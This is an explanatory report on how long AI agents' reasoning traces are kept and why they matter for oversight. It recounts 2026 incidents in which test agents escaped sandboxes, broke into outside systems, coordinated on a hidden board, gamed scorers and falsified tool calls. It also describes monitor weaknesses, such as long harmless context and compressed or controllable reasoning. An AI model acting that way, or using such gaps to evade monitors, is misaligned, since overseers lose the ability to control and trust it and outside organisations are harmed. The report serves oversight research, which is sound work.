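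Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* includes "decision rationale" among the standard fields for every agent operation, but lists leaving personal information in reasoning traces as a mistake. It recommends redacting personal data before the log is stored, which it calls the only reliable point to do so. A recorded reason such as "an urgent meeting fills Thursday" is just as useful without the client's name. But if the agent had confused two clients with the same surname, a reviewer would need at least a separate code for each.

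AWS bases the retention period on the purpose: 7 to 14 days for debugging, 30 to 90 days for running the service, and one to seven years for compliance. A reasoning trace can serve all of these purposes, so the same passage could be kept for a week at one company and seven years at another, depending on the purpose each assigns to it. Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts*, a template for companies that run agents, sets three years for audit entries and policy decisions, but only 90 days for session snapshots and OpenTelemetry data. On that schedule, a company could still prove in the second year that its agent had permission to send an email, but it might no longer be able to reconstruct why the agent sent it.

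### What agent vendors keep by default

Smaller vendors' declarations show that deleting one of these stores can leave another in place. Contentful, which makes software for managing web content, deletes the state of a conversation with its Slack agent after 30 days without activity, but keeps the full transcript of every question and answer indefinitely. It keeps the transcripts so that the agent can answer follow-up questions in the same thread, a purpose that presumably ends when the conversation expires. Contentful can delete individual transcripts on request and plans to add automatic expiry.

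JetBrains keeps the conversation state of its agent, Air Mate, for as long as the agent exists. It saves snapshots of that state for 90 days, with copies in a separate backup store. When a customer deletes an agent, JetBrains deletes its snapshots five days later. Removing the app from Slack does not delete the agents or their snapshots.

An agent's transcripts may be stored even when it runs on models with zero data retention (ZDR). Cursor, a coding agent that runs on other companies' models, has ZDR agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, Cursor told a customer that these agreements cover only what those providers hold. Cursor itself stores its cloud agents' transcripts and snapshots of the virtual machines they work in, because the agents could not work otherwise.

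The larger products are just as uneven. The periods below are defaults from the makers' documentation in 2026.

| Record | Holder | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code session, business account | Anthropic | 30 days |
| Claude Code session, consumer account | Anthropic | 30 days, or 5 years with training allowed |
| Claude Code transcript | User's computer | 30 days |
| Codex transcript | User's computer | No time limit given |
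| Copilot command-line session | User's computer and, for individual users, GitHub | No time limit given |
| Claude Enterprise chat | Anthropic | Indefinite |
| Claude Tag transcript | Anthropic | Until deleted |

Codex users can cap the size of the history file or turn history off. Copilot's command-line tool records prompts, responses, tools used and changed files, and GitHub copies this session data to the user's account unless she opts out. On business plans, an administrator has to enable the copying first. *AI Agent CLI Session Files Analysis* (lin-guanguo, 2025) found that Google's Gemini command-line agent also leaves readable session files on the user's computer, in a folder named "tmp". The folder's name does not mean that the files are deleted automatically.

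Some organisations use Anthropic's Compliance API to access records of their members' activity. For these records, Anthropic stores transcripts of local Claude Code and Cowork sessions for six years by default. A session could be deleted from a programmer's laptop after 30 days while her employer's copy remained for almost six more years.

Default retention periods also change. In August 2025, Anthropic promised in *Data usage* to store transcripts that users sent as feedback on Claude Code for only 30 days, "given their potentially sensitive nature", but the period is now five years. Microsoft has said that Copilot's business plans kept prompts and suggestions for up to 28 days outside the code editor and did not keep them at all inside it. GitHub has since planned to keep chat data for the life of the account, starting no earlier than 28 September 2026.

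Transcripts from Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, had no automatic expiry under the company's *Data lifecycle and deletion* from August 2026. Under the later *Data lifecycle*, an Enterprise customer can have Anthropic delete sessions after 30 to 36,500 days of inactivity, a maximum of about a century.

### What remains after deletion

Deleting data usually takes time, and sometimes more than one step. Anthropic removes a deleted consumer chat from the user's history immediately and from its storage systems within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my data?* Claude Tag's automatic deletion can take up to 30 additional days, so data under a 30-day setting can last about 60 days, and copies may stay in backups for a while after that. Copilot users have to delete twice, because removing the session files from their computer leaves GitHub's copy intact.

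The transcript also keeps a Slack reply that Claude Tag has read if someone later deletes it, and keeps both versions of a message that someone edits. This includes messages from guests, which Anthropic holds as the customer organisation's data. Administrators can delete all of a channel's records, but they cannot delete the transcript of a single thread on its own.

A memory can also remain after the trace it came from is deleted. Suppose the accountant's agent reads about the arrears, reasons that the client's meetings must not move, and saves the note "owes tax, never reschedule". Thirty days later the trace expires, but the note still affects the agent's choices. Deleting the trace has hurt oversight by removing the reasoning behind the note, but has done little for the client's privacy because the note still contains the private fact. Claude Tag's automatic deletion likewise removes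 transcripts but not memory. An administrator can delete a memory entry separately, but as of August 2026 Anthropic kept earlier versions until the customer deleted all the data for that channel or workspace.

The cache is a milder case. With OpenAI's ZDR, the text of the 16:02 step may be gone within seconds while numbers computed from it stay on a machine for 24 hours. These numbers are encrypted and only speed up later requests, and a reviewer could not recover the agent's reasoning from them. It is reasonable to call the trace deleted, but it would be wrong to say that nothing remains until the 24 hours are over.

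It can be hard to check afterwards whether a company has deleted anything. Microsoft's template calls for a log entry for each deletion, recording who deleted what and when, and for keeping that entry for a year. Anthropic records automatic deletions of Enterprise chats in the customer's audit log, but not those of Claude Tag sessions that expire under the automatic setting. An auditor who finds no Claude Tag transcript therefore can't tell from the audit log whether the session expired or never took place.

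A hold suspends deletion. A court can order one, and a provider can impose one for safety reasons. Suppose the software company moved the accountant's agent to Anthropic's API under a zero-data-retention agreement, and a client wrote in despair that he would burn down the tax office. If Anthropic's automated systems flagged the session, Anthropic could keep its inputs and outputs for up to two years, even though the agreement was still in force. Deleting the software company's own transcripts would not affect Anthropic's copy.

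## The argument for keeping traces, tested on real incidents

People who want to keep reasoning traces expect somebody to need them after the task has ended. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some failures show only across many steps or many sessions.
2. People discover many failures late.
3. Reasoning adds something that a record of actions alone does not show.
4. Somebody will review the record and act on it.

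If all four premises are true, deleting a trace when the task ends can destroy the evidence needed to repair a failure. The argument depends on all four together. An archive isn't needed for an error that the accountant notices within the hour, and storing a trace for longer doesn't protect anyone if nobody reads it.

Three cases from 2026, in which agents got into systems they had no permission to enter, provide real dates for testing the argument. All three arose in AI companies' own runs or tests, not in customer traffic under a 30-day rule, so whether 30 days would have been enough is a hypothetical question. Security tests also presumably contain little private correspondence of the kind in the accountant's mailbox. The cases are therefore better evidence of how useful old traces are than of whether keeping them justifies the loss of privacy.

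### What happened, and when the companies found out

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in the test reached the public internet on 8 July, although OpenAI had meant to block their access. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

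Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity on an internal system. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event.

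The earliest signs were much older. According to OpenAI, agents first wrote a file to a shared internal software store on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a file it could not get. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became an unplanned message board.

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found three cases by the next day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how, in each case, a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and then got into an organisation's real systems. The earliest case happened in April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

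The stored test transcripts revealed the three incidents. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of 141,006 reviewed runs, six of which made up the incidents. Anthropic's follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), attributes the models' internet access to a misconfigured test environment and notes that the company had deliberately run them without their cyber safeguards.

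In the third case, on 18 June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. The company learned of it in August.

| Event | Date | When the company found it | Delay | When a 30-day rule would have deleted the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message on OpenAI's internal board | 12 May | A team saw the board in use around 26 May; OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July | About 14 days, then 69 | 11 June |
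| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | 10 August |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three incidents | April | 23 to 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks | May |
| Medicare portal access | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days | 18 July |

Traces kept for 30 days would still have existed when the Hugging Face break-in was discovered, but not when the April incident or the Medicare access was. These three dated cases show that late discovery happens, but not how often. Their delays aren't typical of agent failures in general, because companies rarely publish reports about errors they catch within minutes. The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has recorded 44 cases in which large AI companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results.

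### Failures spread over many runs

Suppose a client sends the accountant a complicated question, and her agent, which runs every four hours, decides that the reply can wait until the next check. The agent makes the same decision at every check for six days. Each decision is defensible on its own, but only a reader with all 36 runs can see that the client never got an answer.

The Hugging Face incident has the same structure on a much larger scale. A note asking for a missing file is a small oddity on its own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents went on to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had access to that board and to about 1,300 transcripts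 with the raw reasoning, and reconstructed what happened by matching messages to the runs that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. A reviewer with only one of those nine transcripts would have seen an agent following somebody's instructions, with no sign of where they came from.

One objection, supported by good evidence, is that a monitor does not need the whole history if it can recognise the harmful act when it happens. OpenAI's coding agent has an optional "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks any tool call that needs higher permissions before the call runs. OpenAI tested this reviewer on runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

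In an experiment on the same question, Anthropic trained a model so that it put bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, says that the company's pre-release audit missed the fault but its monitoring of agents at work detected the harmful behaviour. The trigger was spread over several sessions, but the bugs were visible when the model wrote them.

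But both results concern acts that look bad on their own, and postponing a reply for four hours does not. Counting how often the agent postponed each message would have exposed the problem without storing any reasoning, but somebody would have had to think of doing so beforehand. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that such foresight is often impossible with agents, because agents combine tools, sub-agents and data while running, and the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. Old traces are most valuable for finding patterns that nobody thought to look for. When a company already knows the pattern, a live check or a count can often replace the archive.

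### Why discovery comes late

Anthropic's April incident went unnoticed for about three months, and its risk report from that month helps explain why. Routine monitoring did not cover most of the company's evaluations, the tests it runs on its models, but Anthropic logged most of them so that staff could investigate later. The transcripts therefore went unread until another company's accident prompted Anthropic to search them, which took about a day.

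This also supports the opposite conclusion. If the delay came from nobody looking at the traces, the remedy could be to look sooner and delete sooner. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it made that estimate after learning what to look for, and it acknowledges that hindsight improved its ability to recognise this kind of behaviour in old runs. The monitors' ability to recognise a new kind of failure is much less certain.

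Automated systems also miss problems that people notice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. It adds that some harms are visible only to those affected. Suppose the accountant's agent misfiles the letter about the earlier tax deadline, and a penalty notice arrives seven weeks later. Filing a letter is an ordinary act that would not have triggered an alarm, so the notice is the first sign of trouble. Under a 30-day rule, the reasoning behind the mistake would already have been deleted.

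Keeping a small sample of old traces would reduce the privacy cost, but it would work badly for rare events. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs contained an incident, or about one in 23,500. If the company had kept a random 1% of its runs, the chance of keeping at least one of the six would have been

$$1 - 0.99^6 \approx 0.06$$

or about 6%. Sampling is better suited to measuring common errors, where any few hundred runs contain some examples.

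A record can also expire during an investigation. METR's team first worked at OpenAI from 29 to 31 July, when the July traces were less than 30 days old. It began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On its third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it received a broader set of 1,196, which helped it correct mistakes. For example, the researchers had thought a recurring name on the message board referred to a phase of a project, and learned on that visit that it was the name of an agent. A strict 30-day rule would have deleted the runs of 8 to 13 July between 7 and 12 August, before the third visit, unless OpenAI had suspended deletion.

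The cause of an incident can lie even further back, in training. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from training runs that had shaped the model chiefly responsible for the attack. During one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also increased. The model was sometimes rewarded for finishing a task this way, which would have reinforced the behaviour. Traces from July alone could have shown what the model did, but not that it had been learning to do so during training.

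A problem can come to light after any fixed retention period ends. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even a six-month minimum for logs may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker has built up in small steps. The second premise alone would justify keeping everything forever, so it cannot set a limit.

### What reasoning shows that actions do not

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI needed a reasoning trace to notice that something was wrong. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from a tool that monitors account activity. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It correctly concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but did not know which model was involved. If the aim is only to find and stop an intrusion, action logs may be enough.

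They are less informative about why it happened. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told the magazine that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. METR reached a different view after reading the reasoning and the messages. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents had found a way to produce the required answers without solving them. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers produced that way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers.

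The difference matters for prevention. A company can protect the answers better if agents break in to steal them, but hiding the answers would leave the motive in place if agents break in to learn how to deceive a scorer. The agents' reasoning also showed, as a list of network requests could not, that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway to help the group.

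Even so, access to the traces did not settle what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. The reports from METR and OpenAI, published on the same day, both describe cheating on the test but differ on this point. OpenAI's report still describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Different agents may have had different aims, and a reader of thousands of traces has to decide which passages are representative.

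METR also found cases where the reasoning showed what had happened more accurately than the action log did. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified tool calls so that the recorded command was not the one that ran. In one, the agent expressed excitement in its next passage of reasoning that the substitution had worked. All the falsified entries that METR noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI meant only the earlier training runs it discusses in the same passage.

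A reasoning trace can also help investigators distinguish between explanations that call for different fixes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information doesn't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised it as suspect and complied anyway. The first would call for a clearer separation between emails and instructions, while the second would point to a problem in how the model weighs them. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the email, the outputs and the reasoning trace to decide between the two.

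They sort an agent's errors into four kinds, and the misfiled tax letter could be any of them. The agent may have overlooked the new date (observation), or read it without realising it changed anything (understanding). It may have understood the change but decided the accountant did not need to know (decision-making), or decided to tell her and then failed to send the alert (action execution). The log of the missing alert looks much the same in the first three cases.

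This argument assumes that the written reasoning is related to what produced the action, but models do not always write down what influenced them. The July case offers some support for the assumption, because the agents wrote openly about plans to deceive the scorer. METR did not know why they seemed unconcerned that anyone might read their reasoning, and a model that expected readers might write less openly. Experiments on the reliability of traces test the assumption more directly than these incidents can.

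### Whether anybody reads the record

OpenAI had several chances to act before the break-in. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated linked it to the ExploitGym test and to the improvised board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and fixed the known weaknesses. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

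Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several signs. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the board. The episode is the best evidence against the fourth premise, because the break-in happened even though the records existed and people had looked at some of them. Storing more records would not have changed the advice given on 27 June.

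The argument for keeping the records is that they did eventually lead to action. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and it then changed how it monitors its research. But this justifies keeping traces only where an organisation also pays people to read them and lets those people stop a run. Without both, keeping traces exposes the people mentioned in them with little benefit to those people.

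#### Routine monitoring at Anthropic

Anthropic's April risk report describes an arrangement in which somebody does read traces regularly. It covers work that Anthropic's own staff hand to Claude, not customer traffic. The readers are mostly copies of another model, Claude Opus 4.6, working after the fact:

1. One monitor reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. It covers all such output from the most common agent programs for most internal users, and 5% of other output that includes reasoning and signs of tool use.
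2. A second monitor also sees the instructions and earlier text that the agent was working from. It reads 25% of the steps with an action in the most common programs, 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use, 0.02% of all traffic, and everything the first monitor flags.
3. A further stage discards likely false alarms and summarises the rest. For the second monitor, it removes 95% of the flags.
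4. Researchers read about 50 runs a week themselves and pass on the serious ones.

If the monitor reads a quarter of the steps and picks them independently, the chance that it reads at least one of $n$ steps is $1 - 0.75^n$, or about 94% for a run with 10 such steps. In the traffic sampled at 0.2%, the chance for the same run would be only about 2%.

Anthropic tested the second monitor on several collections of bad behaviour. These are results for the version in use at the time of the report:

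| Test | Detected |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Attacks written by staff in an internal exercise | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or a security risk | 5 of 7 |
| Hard benchmark | 87% |
| The same benchmark after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 63% |
| Best attack strategy found by a METR tester | About 0% |

The drop from 87% to 63% matters for background agents because their runs are long and mostly harmless. The last row shows that an average can hide a complete gap, although Anthropic considers it unlikely that the model would reliably find and use such gaps on its own. The stage that filters out false alarms also drops some real cases. When Anthropic mixed the five staff-written attacks into a day of ordinary traffic, four were still flagged after filtering.

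The system reported several of the most important dangerous actions from the model's internal use, and several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. It did not report two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor had flagged both, but the filter dropped them, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for sabotage and similar risks. An accountant would worry much more about accidental deletion than about sabotage, so a monitor built around the provider's concerns could well miss the incidents that matter most to her.

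Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports problem cases in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The figure counts only what the monitoring caught. In April the second monitor flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read. If that rate still held, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be a real problem. Somebody or something has to read the false alarms too, and the people mentioned in them lose some privacy although the agent did nothing wrong.

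#### OpenAI's changes and the cost of reading

Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning focused on internal coding and largely left out research runs. The company now aims to cover every internal and external workload in which a model has tools. The monitors read the available reasoning together with the actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the staff on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This addresses the failure of 27 June more directly than a longer retention period would, because staff are now expected to pause the activity if they are still unsure.

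METR's investigation gives an idea of how much work it takes to read transcripts afterwards. Most of them were very long, often many millions of tokens. 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens each would contain 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.95 billion words at three words for every four tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years, to read them all. METR's team had six days, so it gave most of the reading to AI agents and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free of charge.

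Those agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the model summarising the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR considers its conclusions less certain as a result, but says the work would have been infeasible in that time without AI.

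The outside reviewers also depended on the company they were reviewing. OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. It let them quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning, for intellectual property reasons. METR says it took no payment and that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR had called for broader access shortly before the investigation began. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into serious incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse training data.

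### What researchers want companies to keep

Ezell and colleagues modelled their proposals on aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes instead of one final error. They want developers and deployers to store complete logs by default, including the inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, the reasoning, and details such as times and anonymised user identifiers. An incident report could then contain a redacted version, while investigators could request the full record. Redaction can keep private facts out of the report, but they remain in the stored logs until somebody deletes them.

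The paper recommends a default retention period, without specifying its length, that the company can extend if an incident needs further investigation. It cites Anthropic's rules for ordinary and flagged sessions as a model. An extension works only if somebody finds the incident before the default period ends. OpenAI could have used one on 20 July to preserve the transcripts that METR received in August. Under a 30-day default, Anthropic would have deleted the traces of its April incident before it went looking for the incident.

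Ezell and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting longer storage where incidents are more likely or could do more harm, even if nobody has reported one. Their examples include agents that help with financial decisions, can make purchases from a user's accounts, or view weapon-related content. The accountant's agent might well qualify because it helps with financial decisions. Its traces would then be kept longer because of its financial work, which is also why they contain details of her clients' debts.

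The paper acknowledges that a thorough investigation may be impossible under zero data retention, and it proposes strict rules on which customers may have that arrangement. According to the paper, such rules should reduce certain incidents, such as deliberate misuse. For example, a provider could refuse the arrangement to a customer it knows nothing about. Strict rules would do less to prevent an agent's own mistakes. A hospital that passes every check can still have an agent that misreads a letter, and the provider would have no stored trace to help it find out why.

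## How far a reviewer or user can rely on a trace

A stored trace helps an investigator only if she can draw correct conclusions from it, which depends on three properties that people often conflate. A trace is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's answer or action, monitorable if a reader can detect misbehaviour from it, and persuasive if the people who see it believe the answer. The company behind the accountant's agent needs a faithful trace to find the cause of a fault. A monitor needs only a monitorable trace to raise an alarm, even if the reasons in it are wrong. A persuasive trace may lead the accountant to approve an action she should have stopped.

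*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) defines monitorability, following Guan and colleagues, as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". Monitorability therefore depends on which property the experimenter chooses, and the same trace can be good evidence on one question and poor evidence on another. For example, the accountant's agent might always write down which appointments it looked up but never mention that it answers friendly clients first.

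*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility (whether a person can read and follow the reasoning) and coverage (roughly, whether the trace contains the reasoning the task needed). It treats faithfulness as separate, needing its own tests. The paper uses human readers as its standard, which gives a lower bound because an AI monitor may understand text that people cannot.

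### How the properties come apart

Suppose an email with hidden instructions makes the accountant's agent send her client list to a stranger, and the agent writes that the stranger is her new bookkeeper. The trace is unfaithful, since the email was the real cause. But it still shows a client list going to an unknown address, which is enough for a monitor to raise an alarm. For this reason, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) does not require complete faithfulness. It allows a trace to include irrelevant reasoning, and to leave out reasoning on harmless tasks. Even this weaker requirement is not met if the model writes no reasoning or writes it in a code, unless developers find a way to translate the hidden reasoning back into readable text.

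A faithful trace can also be hard to monitor. "Thu blk, C2 arr, no mv" could be an exact record of why the agent left Thursday alone, but few reviewers would understand it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a mild form of this in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI could generally follow the model's raw reasoning, but Astra wrote in a more compressed style than its predecessors and used more unclear phrases.

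People can find a text convincing even if it contains no record of how the model reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave some participants answers from the model DeepSeek R1 with justifications that a different model had written afterwards. In 83.0% of cases, participants said the justification helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The figure for R1's own reasoning was 56.5%.

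Conversely, a readable trace can make people more doubtful. *ReTrace* (2025) describes a tool that displays traces as diagrams, and some people who tried it reported more doubt after seeing the model hesitate and repeatedly check itself. The accountant might distrust a sound decision because the agent changed its answer three times before reaching it.

### Whether models mention the hints they use

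Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer, so researchers plant one. A typical test of faithfulness works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question many times and count the answers.
2. Ask it again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor favours answer C.
3. If C becomes more common, conclude that the hint influenced the model.
4. Check whether the traces that end in C mention the hint.

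Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that models' written reasoning can leave out the factors that determine their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported a similar result for reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. These findings are still a good reason not to assume that a trace is complete. But the models they tested have since been replaced several times, so the reported rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent leaves something out.

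The third step is hard because nobody can tell exactly which answers the hint caused. If the model picks C in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it, the hint caused at least 40 of the 60 C answers, but up to 20 might have been C anyway. If 30 of those 60 traces mention the hint, that is half of all the C answers but could be three quarters of those the hint caused. To deal with this, OpenAI discards results where a planted change had a detectable effect in fewer than 10% of cases.

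OpenAI still uses planted changes, but a second model now judges whether the change influenced the answer. In the Health Queries: Patient Opinion test, the change shifted Astra's answers overall, but the trace contained a reason that looked independent of the change. Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed this evidence in the answers.

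For the accountant, an equivalent would be an agent that moves angry clients up the list and writes in each trace that their deadlines are close. Each trace would look reasonable on its own. She could discover the pattern only by comparing many decisions, including some about polite clients with equally close deadlines.

### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

The incidents in the previous section suggested that action logs can be enough to notice an intrusion but often leave its cause unclear. OpenAI has tested this more systematically with an evaluation suite by Guan and colleagues. A model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and OpenAI compares the answer with the truth. Depending on the test, the question is whether a planted change influenced the model, which steps the model took to reach a solution, or whether the result has a certain property,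 such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The monitor's score depends on how many real cases it catches (the true positive rate, TPR) and how many innocent ones it correctly clears (the true negative rate, TNR). Before corrections for noise, it is the product of the two:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores zero, because it clears none of the honest work.

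OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was a substantially better monitor with access to the reasoning than with access to actions alone. Monitoring also generally improved as the monitored models wrote longer reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in much smaller models. In several examples from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the reasoning explicitly described how a planted cue had affected the answer, but the final answer left this out, even though the prompt asked for a brief explanation. These examples were selected, so they illustrate the gap but don't reliably measure its size.

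How much a trace adds to a log of actions depends on the kind of failure. OpenAI expects that many highly destructive acts would look bad enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the agent's reasoning. An honest mistake is harder to tell from deliberately poor work, because the actions can be identical. A log would show that the accountant's agent had deleted her calendar, but not whether it had misfiled the tax letter on purpose.

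More text does not always help the monitor. In a test of whether models obtain consent before acting, two of Sol's violations went undetected because the monitor failed to track events in long reasoning, such as whether approval came before or after the code ran. A monitor given only Astra's reasoning made a different kind of error, because the user had given approval in a later message that was not included. This is another reason to keep approvals and their times with the trace.

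### Why GPT-6 Astra's traces reveal less

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledged that the model's monitorability had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. This affects consumer agents directly, because Astra powers Dots. The comparison depends on what the monitor sees:

| The monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Inputs and reasoning | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
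| Inputs, outputs, tool calls and their results | Higher |
| All of these | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the fall comes from Astra's traces being shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, so they omit evidence the monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed in three tests but remained in two, including the one on patient opinion.

In a test with impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as normal code organisation, whereas Sol more openly described it as getting around the constraint. OpenAI does not think Astra's wording was necessarily deliberate, but either way a reviewer has to recognise the workaround from a description that makes it sound routine.

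The improvement in action-only monitoring is less reassuring than it looks. Some of it came from answers that were more open about the planted information. In another test, Astra scored better only because it hid its violation less well, and OpenAI says two other gains are not meaningful.

#### Doing more without writing

Astra also needs written reasoning less than Sol does. AISI found that, without writing any reasoning first, Astra has a 50% success rate on competition mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure is 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

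The figure doesn't apply directly to office work, which differs from competition mathematics. But a person needs only a few seconds to choose Friday over Thursday. If a model can solve problems that take a person half an hour, and do so without writing anything, it can presumably make most of the accountant's scheduling decisions that way too. Her agent's traces could then contain the least reasoning about the ordinary decisions that make up most of its work.

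Astra is also better than Sol and GPT-5.5 at following instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. OpenAI calls this controllability and treats it as undesirable, because a trace is better evidence if the model cannot shape it. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In AISI's own test, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. In both sets of tests, control became harder as the reasoning got longer.

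OpenAI also instructed Astra to avoid detection, and it sometimes succeeded, especially when the monitor saw only its reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions usually did much better, though they were unreliable at recognising deliberate underperformance. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without written reasoning.

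*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes that conclusion. It gives the example of a conspirator who knows that the secret police will read his notebook, but can still use it for train times if he leaves out his plans for the revolution. Similarly, a model may need to write down the harmless parts of a task but be able to work out the incriminating part without writing. This seems logically right, so a test has to identify which part of a task requires written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* proposes several levels of necessity for this purpose, instead of a yes or no.

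A reviewer can still learn a good deal from Astra's traces. Apollo, an outside organisation that tested the model, found that it wrote about being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo needed the traces, as well as the actions, to conclude that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in the tests was not strong evidence about its conduct elsewhere.

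#### The dispute over the cause

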